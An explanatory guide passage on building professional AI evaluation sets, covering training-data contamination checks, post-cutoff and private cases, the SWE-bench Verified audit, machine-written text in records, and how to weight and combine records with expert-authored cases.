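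Scoring can cost more than writing the cases, and it has to be repeated for every new model. For GDPval, experts made nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 over the 220 public tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so doing them separately would take about 2,000 hours per model, though graders could save time by ranking several pieces of work together. OpenAI's automated grader is cheaper and agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Using shorter tasks also lowers the cost. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal experts' median time per evaluation was between 12 and 22 minutes on several typical tasks.

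Writing new cases reduces the work of getting permission and de-identifying data, but experts must invent the details that records would supply. Both approaches need a second expert, a rubric and graders. None of these projects measured the hours needed to produce the same cases both ways, so a builder who has access to records should have experts prepare ten cases from each source and log their time before committing a budget to either.

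## Checking whether the model has already met the cases

If a case or its answer was in a model's training data, the model's score on that case partly measures memory. This is a risk with professional records, many of which have been public for years. A case that an expert finished last week avoids the problem, because no model can have trained on it yet.

Suppose a model has seen 30% of the cases in a test. It gets 95% of those right and 70% of the rest, so its score is

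0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 70% = 77.5%

If the model would have got 70% of the familiar cases right without having seen them, exposure has added 7.5 points to its score. Another model that has seen none of the cases and gets 74% right is better, but would rank below it.

Exposure can take four forms:

- The model has seen the text of a case but not the answer, such as a patient's question on a forum where nobody replied.
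- The model has seen the answer, with or without the text of the case.
- The model has seen a close variant, such as another write-up of the same patient.
- The model has learned the style of the generator that wrote its training data, and the test contains text in that style.

A model can learn answers indirectly. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment tribunal decisions, warns that later judgments and commentary may enter the training data. A model could then have learned who won a case without being trained on the judgment itself.

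*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching very large text collections, separates copies of a test item that include the answer from copies of the question alone. It also traces how items got into the collections. Some benchmarks had taken their items from the internet. In other cases, online quizzes had reused a benchmark's items, or a blog or research paper had printed one as an example. A builder who wants to include an example in a paper should therefore use a case that isn't in the test.

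### Which sources models have probably seen

| Source | Likely exposure | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Published case reports and court opinions | High | Developers include them in training collections |
| Restricted research databases | Moderate | Researchers train models on them or pass on excerpts |
| Unreleased institutional records | Low | A hospital or firm trains a model on them, or staff paste them into a chatbot |
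| New authored cases | Lowest | The author adapted a published case or used a chatbot |

The first row is well documented. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open training collection, includes articles from PubMed Central (an archive of medical papers) and 40 million pages of American court decisions. *Pile of Law* (2022) contains about 4.5 million court opinions and about 2 million docket entries and court filings, so using the parties' filings to avoid leakage doesn't guarantee that the material is new to the model.

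Developers also train on case reports deliberately. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) turned open-access reports into diagnostic cases. *TRAP* (2026), which uses the same public set, reports 14,489 cases, 13,092 of them for training. After training on them, one small model's accuracy on the held-out cases improved by 31%. The model may have become better at diagnosis or more familiar with how doctors write case reports, and a test made of case reports can't distinguish between the two. Because VivaBench also draws on published case reports, a model trained on this set may already have seen some of its patients, described in different words.

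Restricted databases are harder to classify. Users of the MIMIC hospital database must sign an agreement, but *EarlyDx* (2026) notes that text derived from it circulates widely. For unreleased records, the main danger is testing a model that the institution trained itself. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on 10,000 clinical records, using only the most recent record for each patient. This is sensible because a patient with several notes could otherwise appear in both the training data and the test.

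Unreleased records and new authored cases lose their advantage once someone publishes them. For example, the 45 vignettes that Semigran and colleagues assembled in 2015 had been public for eight years when Kopka and colleagues tested language models on them in late 2023, while the Reddit posts had been public for a few months. Familiarity could explain part of the models' seven-point lead on the older vignettes, which is calculated by counting all levels of urgency equally.

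Sending cases to a provider that keeps its inputs can have the same effect, because the provider may use them to train a later model. The questions usually don't include the answers, but an automated grader needs the reference answer or the rubric, so a tester who uses a hosted model as the grader sends that too. The contract should forbid storing or training on anything sent to either the tested model or the grader.

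### Text search and completion probes

When a model's training data are open, a builder can search them for the test cases. Developers also remove training texts that match a test. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes filtering a collection of PubMed articles this way, dropping every text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test item. Overlap was an obvious risk for the benchmark PubMedQA, which takes its questions from article titles and its answers from the conclusions of the abstracts.

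Matching runs of words can miss contamination and can also flag cases the model has never seen. A paraphrase or translation can give away the answer without sharing 13 words in a row with the case. The 15-word phrase "lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally, no wheezes, rales or rhonchi, heart regular rate and rhythm" appears in many notes about different patients. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports many false alarms from its overlap detectors and treats a match as circumstantial evidence, not as proof that a model trained on the item. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading commercial models.

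A completion probe needs only access to the model. The tester gives it the first part of a case and compares its continuation with the original. Wu and colleagues, who built BRIDGE from clinical texts, asked each model five times per sample for the next five tokens (words or pieces of words). They found little sign of exposure for most datasets. The probe gave higher readings for two models on datasets that had been part of their training, which is evidence that it can detect heavy exposure. One of the two datasets, n2c2 2018, consists of hospital notes that researchers can get only under a data use agreement.

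*EarlyDx* used a better control. It cut radiology reports from MIMIC in the middle of the findings, had models continue them, and compared each continuation with both the true ending and a random report. Radiologists use so many standard phrases that some overlap is inevitable, so only overlap beyond that found with the random report counts as evidence of memory. Two commercial models matched a small fraction of ten-token runs exactly, while the random reports matched none. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could still be a stock phrase. *EarlyDx* concludes that the result doesn't establish memorisation, but that nobody can rule out exposure.

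*MedFact* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark of Chinese medical texts, draws a stronger conclusion from a similar probe. The models' continuations shared hardly any words with the originals, which the researchers took as a strong indication that the models had not seen the benchmark before. This is good evidence against verbatim recall, but a model can remember that a patient had a rare tumour without being able to recite the report, so the probe does not show whether the models had seen the answers.

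Another approach is to ask the model to pick a case's original wording from a list that also contains paraphrases. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) adapted this method for SARA, a set of tax-law problems. Models sometimes choose an answer because of its position in the list, so the researchers added a version with four paraphrases and "none of the above" to measure this bias. Without this correction, a model that usually chooses option A would seem to remember cases whose original wording was listed as option A.

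### Cases from after the training cutoff

A model can't have trained on a document that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used this fact to test for memorisation in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Their benchmark consists of 304 clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A model starts with a short summary of the patient, asks for further findings and tests, and then gives a diagnosis.

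Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases until they had finished designing their diagnostic system. Most of these cases appeared after the tested models' training cutoffs. If the models had relied on memory, they should have done worse on the newer cases, but they tended to do better on them than on the full set. The researchers conclude that memorisation didn't drive their system's gains.

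That is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it is weaker than one caption in the paper suggests. The caption describes the newer cases as "provably outside the training corpora", while the main text says only that most of them came after the cutoffs. The newer cases may also have been easier, which could hide an advantage from memory on the older ones. Comparing doctors' scores on both sets could have helped to settle this, but the 21 physicians in the study attempted only the newer cases.

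An earlier model can provide the missing comparison if its training ended before either group of cases appeared. In a made-up example, the earlier model scores 60% on the older cases and 66% on the newer ones, which suggests the newer ones are six points easier. The tested model scores 80% on the older cases and 78% on the newer ones. It should have scored about six points higher on the newer cases but scored two points lower, so exposure could explain about eight points of its score on the older cases. This assumes the difference in difficulty affects both models equally, which is a strong assumption if one is much more capable.

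People building an evaluation often don't know a model's training cutoff. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) kept only case reports from July 2024 onwards, a date that suited two models with known cutoffs. For models whose developers hadn't disclosed a cutoff, the researchers relied on release dates and similar performance. Similar scores are poor evidence of a similar cutoff, because a weaker model that has seen more of the cases can match a stronger one that has seen fewer.

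Details of a case may also have been public before its publication date. A patient's doctors may have presented the case at a conference a year before the journal published it, and newspapers may have reported a dispute long before the court ruled. Using recent cases also helps only for a while. The case reports from July 2024 were new to the models of early 2025, but models released since then may well have trained on them.

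A model with web search can look up the answer to a published case during the test, even if it never trained on that case. For this reason, Nori and colleagues told their physicians not to use search engines. A tester can switch off search for published cases, but doctors may use the product with search on. With unpublished cases, the tester can leave search on.

### Changing the names, the wording or the facts

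If a model recognises a case by its details, changing those details should lower its score. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) tested this on CaseHOLD, a benchmark of passages from American court opinions. In each passage, a court cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five holdings (statements of what the earlier court decided) belongs in the passage. The researcher had a language model replace the names and citations with plausible invented ones and leave the legal reasoning unchanged.

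*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) repeated the check with newer models. Given only the citation, the strongest models still picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing, so they had clearly learned a good deal of case law. Yet replacing the names and citations in the full passages lowered the models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points.

Most of their performance therefore doesn't depend on the names. But the rest of each passage stayed nearly the same, and a model might recognise a judge's sentences as easily as a party's name. Demir acknowledges that the check can't rule out exposure to the passages. A fuller paraphrase would remove more of these clues but could make the case easier or harder, so experts should confirm that the problem and the answer haven't changed.

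Changing a fact that determines the answer is a more demanding check. If a patient's published diagnosis was a drug reaction, the builder can remove the drug from the history and see whether the model still diagnoses a drug reaction. If it does, that suggests it memorised the case, although a model can also fail on a changed case for other reasons. When Demir removed the correct holding and added the option "none", six language models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Having memorised the correct holding should have made its absence easier to detect, so these errors probably reflect a tendency to avoid answering "none".

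### NOHARM's public and private cases

A builder can keep some cases private and compare models' scores on them with their scores on the published ones. Wu and colleagues released 30% of the NOHARM benchmark in June 2026 and kept 70% private. Models that did well on the public cases also did well on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.95.

They also deliberately contaminated two systems to see what contamination would look like. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases and their recommended answers in its prompt, and they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on 330 public examples. Both systems were nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. No model in the main evaluation showed this pattern.

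This test is good at catching a developer who trains heavily on the public cases. Both contaminated systems had very heavy exposure, however. MedGemma went through its 330 examples four times, whereas a model trained on the cases once among billions of other documents might gain only a few points. A gap that small is hard to detect. If graders marked each case right or wrong and a model got 75% right, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 19 points between 30 public and 70 private cases. NOHARM gives partial credit, which reduces this uncertainty. Comparing one model's gap with other models' gaps also helps, since all the models are tested on the same cases.

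The correlation is even weaker evidence about exposure. It would still be 0.95 if exposure had raised every model's score on the public cases by ten points, because it mainly shows that the models rank in a similar order on both sets.

The comparison would also miss exposure that affects both sets equally. A developer could study the public rubrics, learn that long lists of follow-up advice score well, and train a model to write them. The model's scores would then rise on the private cases too, although it had never seen them. Finding no sign of exposure in the other models is also less surprising than it seems, because Wu and colleagues tested some of them before releasing anything.

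Private cases also leave the builder's computer. The eight language models that suggested actions for the rubric received every case, and Wu and colleagues later graded the responses with Gemini models through Google's service. They asked the providers of the clinical search tools for access without data retention. That was the right precaution, but a builder needs the same protection at every earlier step.

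### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Software offers the clearest example of work records that became a poor test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a bug or a requested feature and has to change the code. Automated tests that the model can't see check whether the change works. The descriptions, the programmers' solutions and the projects' code are all public.

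OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID to reproduce the description and the solution. GPT-5 had access to the official solution and might have revealed it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for such leaks.

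Persistent questioning of this kind can find memorized material that a single completion probe misses. But the audit doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score, so nobody can use it to correct an old score.

Experienced software engineers also reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 hadn't solved them reliably, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set, but the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the 500 were faulty.

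Flawed tests and prior exposure make each other worse. In one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description never asked for, so a programmer could do everything requested and still fail. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a particular version of the software. Flawed tests therefore favor models that remember the original solution, and exposure can raise scores most on the least fair tasks.

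OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder signs of memorization. It then audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The original descriptions came from colleagues who could discuss the problem at length, and the tests were written to check one particular change. Using less familiar records reduced contamination but did not fix the reference answers.

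OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing. That would make it less likely that models have already seen the tasks, at least until someone publishes them, as has happened with 220 of the GDPval tasks. The evidence on flawed tests supports having experts check every task more than it supports abandoning records, because OpenAI didn't run the same audit on a comparable set of newly written tasks, which might also contain mistakes.

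If the builder publishes cases, OpenAI recommends putting the files behind a password and including a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training. The string works only if developers filter for it and nobody copies the case without it.

### Machine-written text in records and authored cases

A record from 2026 may contain text that no professional wrote. A doctor may use software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, and a lawyer may ask a chatbot for the first draft of a filing. An expert who agrees to write 20 cases for a test may also use AI to draft them in order to meet a deadline.

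Good estimates of how often this happens are scarce. Wu and colleagues state that 66% of American physicians use language models, citing an American Medical Association survey on AI in health care that covered 2023 and 2024. Because the figure counts doctors, one who looks up a drug dose once a month counts as much as one who has software draft every note. A builder therefore can't use it to estimate how many notes in an archive are machine-written. Rates for experts who write test cases are even harder to find.

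In law, the best-known numbers are counts of mistakes. Demir cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. The database has no count of all filings, so these figures aren't rates. They also leave out chatbot-written filings with no errors or with errors that nobody noticed. The database includes some judges' orders, so a builder should check the citations in a ruling before using it as a reference answer.

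Builders often have good reasons for adding machine-written text themselves. In the Microsoft benchmark, a language model answers the tested model's questions about the patient. If the published case doesn't mention a test result, the answering model invents a plausible one, because the reply "not available" had revealed which questions didn't lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of these answers and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis. They checked for clues to the diagnosis and other inappropriate answers, but not for patterns typical of a particular model.

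*TRAP* describes the cases from *MedCaseReasoning* as clinician-authored. Clinicians wrote the original reports, but a language model wrote the test versions. In NOHARM, specialists chose the 1,000 variants from lists drafted by a language model. A builder who reads only the short description of such a set could easily assume that people wrote all of it.

### Independence from the generator

Machine-written text does the most damage when the tested model learned from the same generator. Demir's study gives an example of how much one model can inherit from another. Jev is a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 CaseHOLD items without showing it the correct answers. Some items in this version of the test had no correct holding, so the right answer was "none".

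| Model | Correct | Wrongly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 24.6% |
| Jev | 63.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 7.2% |

The model trained on Jev's probabilities became about as accurate as Jev and answered "none" almost as often when a correct holding was available. The version trained on correct answers made this mistake much less often. If Jev had also supplied the test's reference answers, the model trained on its probabilities would probably have scored well above 63.8%, because the mistakes it shared with Jev would have been marked correct. That model learned from Jev's probabilities rather than from cases Jev wrote, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly a model picks up a generator's prose.

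Checking dates is the simplest way to screen records for AI-written text. A note can't contain text from a model that didn't exist when it was written, and notes from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are unlikely to contain text from any chatbot. But the oldest published records have also had the most time to enter models' training data. Old records that the institution never released avoid both problems, though experts have to check whether the right treatment or the law has changed since. For newer records, the builder can ask when each department began using drafting software and leave out notes written after that.

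For newly written cases, the builder needs evidence of how the expert worked. The builder can have experts write in a supervised session without access to a chatbot, in an editor that saves every version. If a finished paragraph appears all at once in the saved versions, the builder has reason to ask where it came from. Asking colleagues to guess whether a chatbot wrote the finished case is less useful, because experts often can't tell.

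After the experts have finished, the builder can also give the generator the same briefs and compare its cases with theirs. Long shared phrases, or the same unusual complication in both versions of a case, suggest that the expert used the generator or a similar model. These overlaps can also come from a textbook, so the builder should ask the expert before rejecting the case.

Both versions are then useful for testing. Suppose the tested model, which was trained on the generator's data, scores 86% on the generator's cases and 72% on the experts' cases, while an unrelated model scores 80% and 76%. The tested model's score drops 14 points on the experts' cases and the unrelated model's drops only 4, so familiarity with the generator could explain the 10-point difference. Experts should supply the reference answers for both versions. People or an unrelated model should do the grading, since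 a grader from the generator's family may score that generator's style more favorably.

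## Combining both sources in one test set

A builder with access to both records and expert authors can draw cases from each. The purpose of the test determines which source should supply most of them.

| Purpose | Main source | Supplementary source | Fault to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate performance in use | Random sample of records | Authored cases for situations the archive lacks | The archive leaves out part of the population |
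| Check a defined rule or skill | Authored cases | Records in which the rule applies | The wording reveals the answer |
| Find rare, dangerous failures | Authored cases | Records of past failures | Readers take the failure rate for an everyday error rate |
| Check for a generator's habits | Unreleased records from before the generator existed | Cases that experts wrote without a chatbot | The generator's text has got into either source |

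To estimate performance in use, the builder needs randomly sampled records, because these reproduce the archive's mix of cases. Expert-written cases can then cover people the archive leaves out, such as callers who hung up before anyone opened a file.

Authored cases are better for checking a rule because experts can vary one feature and hold the rest constant. But a question about the right drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys already directs the model to the kidneys. In a real chart, the kidney result may be on page six while the doctor is asking about a rash. Including some records like this in the test set will show whether the model applies the rule when the question doesn't mention the kidneys.

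Archives contain few rare, dangerous cases, so experts have to write most of them. Language models are a poor substitute for these experts. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, points out that generators portray rare conditions and dangerous edge cases least faithfully because their training data contains the fewest examples of them. Records of past failures add problems that no expert would have thought of.

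Old, unreleased records are the safest choice for checking a generator's habits because they are too old for the generator to have been involved. Authored cases help show whether a low score on the records comes from those habits or from the records being messy.

### Three ways to combine cases

The simplest method is to keep records and authored cases in separate parts and publish a score for each, because a single score for a mixed set is hard to interpret. HealthBench Professional, for example, includes conversations in which doctors were looking for weaknesses, and the overall score of ChatGPT for Clinicians doesn't separate its performance on those from its performance on the rest.

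Experts can also write variations of a case based on a real record, changing one fact at a time. Suppose a man has bumped his head and feels well. If he takes a blood thinner, the advice may change from watching him at home to sending him to hospital. If he tripped on a kerb instead of slipping on wet leaves, the advice should stay the same. The experts decide which changes matter and check that each version is still plausible.

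A test needs some changes that alter the correct answer and some that don't. NOHARM's variants, for example, should never alter the answer, so a model that ignored every changed detail would score as well on them as on the original cases. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, concentrated on changes that do alter it. They edited items from ten language datasets by hand, without seeing any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. Those models are now old, but the method still applies.

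Gardner and colleagues also measured how often a model got every version of an item right. This standard is strict, because a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each version right would get all four versions of a case right only 41% of the time. Even a model that passes may not have mastered the problem, because experts can write only a few of the possible variations.

Ten versions of one record also carry less information than ten separate records. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Suppose a test has 30 records in ten versions each, and a model's results on two versions of the same record have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 cases then carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55 independent ones.

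Authored cases can also cover situations missing from the archive, such as a drug that went on sale last month or a law that has just taken effect. The archive can't show how common these situations will be, so the builder has to assume a range. If they make up 2% to 10% of future matters, and a model scores 90% on the archive's cases and 60% on the authored ones, its overall accuracy is between 87.0% and 89.4%.

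If the archive contains similar cases, the builder can count them to estimate a weight. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* tried this on its own vignettes, partly because the original weights are harder to interpret after doctors edit the text.

### A design with 300 cases

Suppose 1% of the matters that reach an advice service are dangerous. The builder draws 200 records at random, sets aside the dangerous ones (about two) for a later check, and replaces them with routine records. The builder also has experts write 100 dangerous cases.

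A model gets 90% of the routine records and 60% of the dangerous cases right. Its unweighted score is

(180 + 60) / 300 = 80%

and its weighted score is

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 60% = 89.7%

The 80% would be correct only for a service where a third of matters were dangerous. The estimate for this service is 89.7%, but the dangerous cases barely affect that figure. A model that got all of them wrong would still score 89.1%. The builder should therefore publish the 60% score on dangerous cases beside the weighted score.

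For *n* independent cases and an accuracy of *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). This gives 2.1 percentage points for the 200 routine records and 4.9 for the 100 dangerous cases. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error in each direction. A random sample of 300 records would contain about three dangerous ones, so the standard error for dangerous cases would be about 28 points.

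| Design | Standard error, overall accuracy | Standard error, dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random records | 1.8 points | About 28 points |
| 200 routine records and 100 authored cases | 2.1 points | 4.9 points |

The mixed design makes the overall estimate slightly less precise and the estimate for dangerous cases far more precise.

Even the 28 points are only a rough guide. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas tend to give error bars that are much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If the model got all three dangerous records right, the formula above would give a standard error of zero, but by an exact calculation the results would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 29% to 100%.

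If the archive contains enough dangerous records, the builder can draw a stratified sample and do without authored cases. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines related methods for language models that work with code. Some of these methods weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a file with a 2% chance counts as fifty files.

Authored cases have no selection probability because nobody drew them from a list. Giving them a weight of 1% is justified only if they are as hard for the model as real cases of the same kind.

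### Testing whether authored cases are as hard as real ones

If that assumption is wrong, the overall score barely changes. Suppose the model would get only 40% of real dangerous cases right, instead of the 60% it got on the authored ones. The weighted score drops from 89.7% to 89.5%, but mistakes on dangerous cases rise by half, from 40 to 60 in every hundred.

To test the assumption, the builder can collect a small set of real dangerous cases, mix them in with the authored ones, and have the same graders score both. Finding 20 such cases by random sampling would mean reading about 2,000 records. Searching the archive by diagnosis is quicker, but it finds only cases a professional recognised, which may be easier.

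Suppose the model gets 12 of the 20 real cases right, or 60%, the same as on the authored cases. This match is only weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy on real cases runs from about 39% to 78%, and the authored cases could still be up to about 24 points easier or harder than the real ones. If the model's true accuracy on real cases were 40%, a comparison of this size would detect the difference only about four times in ten.

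Testing more models on the same cases helps a little. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) measures a question's difficulty by the average score of several models, so one model's weakness doesn't make the question look hard. The builder can do the same and add scores from practising professionals. But even 50 models can't make up for having only 20 real cases, which may happen to be unusually easy or hard.

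The builder can learn more by reading the model's mistakes. For example, the model may miss a stroke in the real records because nobody wrote down when the symptoms began, whereas the experts always included a time in the cases they wrote. The experts can then remove the time from some of their cases and accept "find out when it started" as part of the right answer. This makes their cases more realistic, but the builder needs new real cases to check the revised set fairly.

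A large difference is easier to interpret. If the model got only five of the 20 real cases right, chance probably wouldn't explain the gap. The builder should then base the estimate for dangerous cases on the real ones, with their wide margin of error, and use the authored cases only to find failures and compare models.

### When the model learned from synthetic data

To apply this design to a model trained on synthetic data, the builder adds a third part of generated cases that the model didn't see in training. A high score on this part alone proves little. In the study by Bazgir and colleagues, even a deliberately unrealistic version of the artificial records scored above the minimum on one of the team's two sets of checks. According to the 2026 survey, a model can do poorly on real text in ways that held-out synthetic tests can't detect, and the most trustworthy method is to train on synthetic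 data and test on real data, though this is still uncommon.

*Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) gives an example of a generator's habit. Lehmann and Werthebach had Gemini 3.7 Flash write German discharge letters with placeholders for personal details, and told it to add no other personal details. A second check found 88 unwanted details in 75 of the 1,150 letters, and 47 of them were ages. In most of those letters, the generator had added an age that wasn't in the plan. Lehmann and Werthebach discarded the letters with unwanted details, but their check wouldn't catch a habit that broke no rule, such as always giving the main complaint first.

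Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, tested models on both real and generated letters. The models had to read a letter about a patient with epilepsy and work out how often the patient had seizures. GPT-5 had written the generated letters. The percentages of correct answers in one comparison were:

| Training letters | Tested on real letters | Tested on generated letters |
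|---|---|---|
| Generated | 75.5 | 73.8 |
| Real | 78.2 | 51.3 |

Synthetic training was 22.5 points better on generated letters but 2.7 points worse on real ones, so a tester with only generated letters would have concluded strongly in its favor. Part of the gap on generated letters may come from differences in how the two groups of models learned to write their answers.

The model trained on generated letters had an advantage on them, but the top row doesn't show it because the real and generated sets have different mixes of cases. The frequency was unknown in 54% of the real letters and 27% of the generated ones, and models found this category easiest. Gan and colleagues report the accuracy of one model trained on generated letters in each category of real letter. If the real letters had the same mix as the generated set, its accuracy on them would have been about 66%, roughly eight points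 below the 73.8% in the table. The estimate is rough because four of the ten categories contain fewer than ten real letters.

Two neurologists who read a sample of the letters noticed that the generated ones had too much detail, had implausibly short gaps between appointments and often used "per". A model could learn to look for phrases like "two per week" and then miss "most weekends" in a letter written by a doctor.

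The builder's scores may show that a model does well on generated cases but fails on records, authored cases, or both.

| Where the model does poorly | Likely explanation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Records and authored cases | It relies on the generator's habits | The generated cases are easier, or its training data contained near-copies of them |
| Records only | It can't cope with gaps, shorthand and clutter | The recorded answers are wrong, de-identification removed important facts, or the authors used the generator |
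| Authored cases only | It is weak on the situations the experts chose | It has seen the records before, the records leak the answer, or the experts' answers are too narrow |

In the 300-case design, all the records are routine and all the authored cases are dangerous, so a model that does poorly only on the authored cases may have trouble with the experts' writing or with dangerous cases from any source. The 20 real dangerous cases help to distinguish these explanations, and adding about 50 authored routine cases would help too. The generated part should also contain both routine and dangerous cases.

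An unrelated model and a few professionals should also take all three parts, to show whether a part is harder for everyone or only for the tested model.

A good score on real records can also be misleading if the generator worked from similar records. Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten base letters adapted from real ones at King's College Hospital in London, and their real test letters came from the same hospital, so the models may have learned some of the hospital's style. Testing on letters from a second hospital would show how much this raised their scores.

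Researchers disagree about whether to test synthetic-trained models on real text. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) avoids doing so in its main comparison because differences in writing style could distort the result. Instead, it compares models trained and tested on synthetic notes with models trained and tested on real ones. This makes sense for testing whether rewritten notes are as useful for prediction as the originals. But a hospital choosing a model has to know whether the model can read the hospital's own notes, including their style.

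The records' writing style can still help explain a low score. An expert can test this by rewriting 30 of them in full sentences and a tidy order, without using a chatbot or adding or removing any facts. If the model then does much better, the low score was due more to how the records were written than to the model's professional judgment.

### What a published test should disclose

Short descriptions of a test set can leave its origin unclear. *MDIA* (2026), which evaluates a diagnostic system on HealthBench Professional, describes the same set as "physician-generated conversations" and as "real clinician chats". A reader can't tell from these phrases whether a particular question came up at work. The builder should publish the following information, for each case where possible:

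- Origin: whether the case is record-derived, reconstructed, authored or generated, and who or what wrote its final wording.
- Sampling frame: which list the records came from, what period it covers and how many records of each kind it contains, so that readers can reweight the scores.
- Exclusions: how many cases the builder dropped at each step and why, including those on which experts disagreed.
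- Edits: what the builder changed for privacy, what the builder added for clarity and how many cases each kind of change affected.
- Basis of the reference answer: whether it comes from the recorded decision, the later outcome or expert review, and whether the experts knew the outcome.
- Dates: when the professional wrote the record or the expert wrote the case, when the builder froze the set and when each model took the test.
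- Release status: which cases are public, when the builder released them and which outside services received the private ones.

Dates and release status are most useful together. Wu and colleagues, for example, mark the models they tested after releasing NOHARM's sample cases, so readers know which results to check for prior exposure.

Some of these details could help identify a patient or client. In those cases, the builder can publish the year and type of institution and let an independent auditor see the exact entry under a confidentiality agreement.
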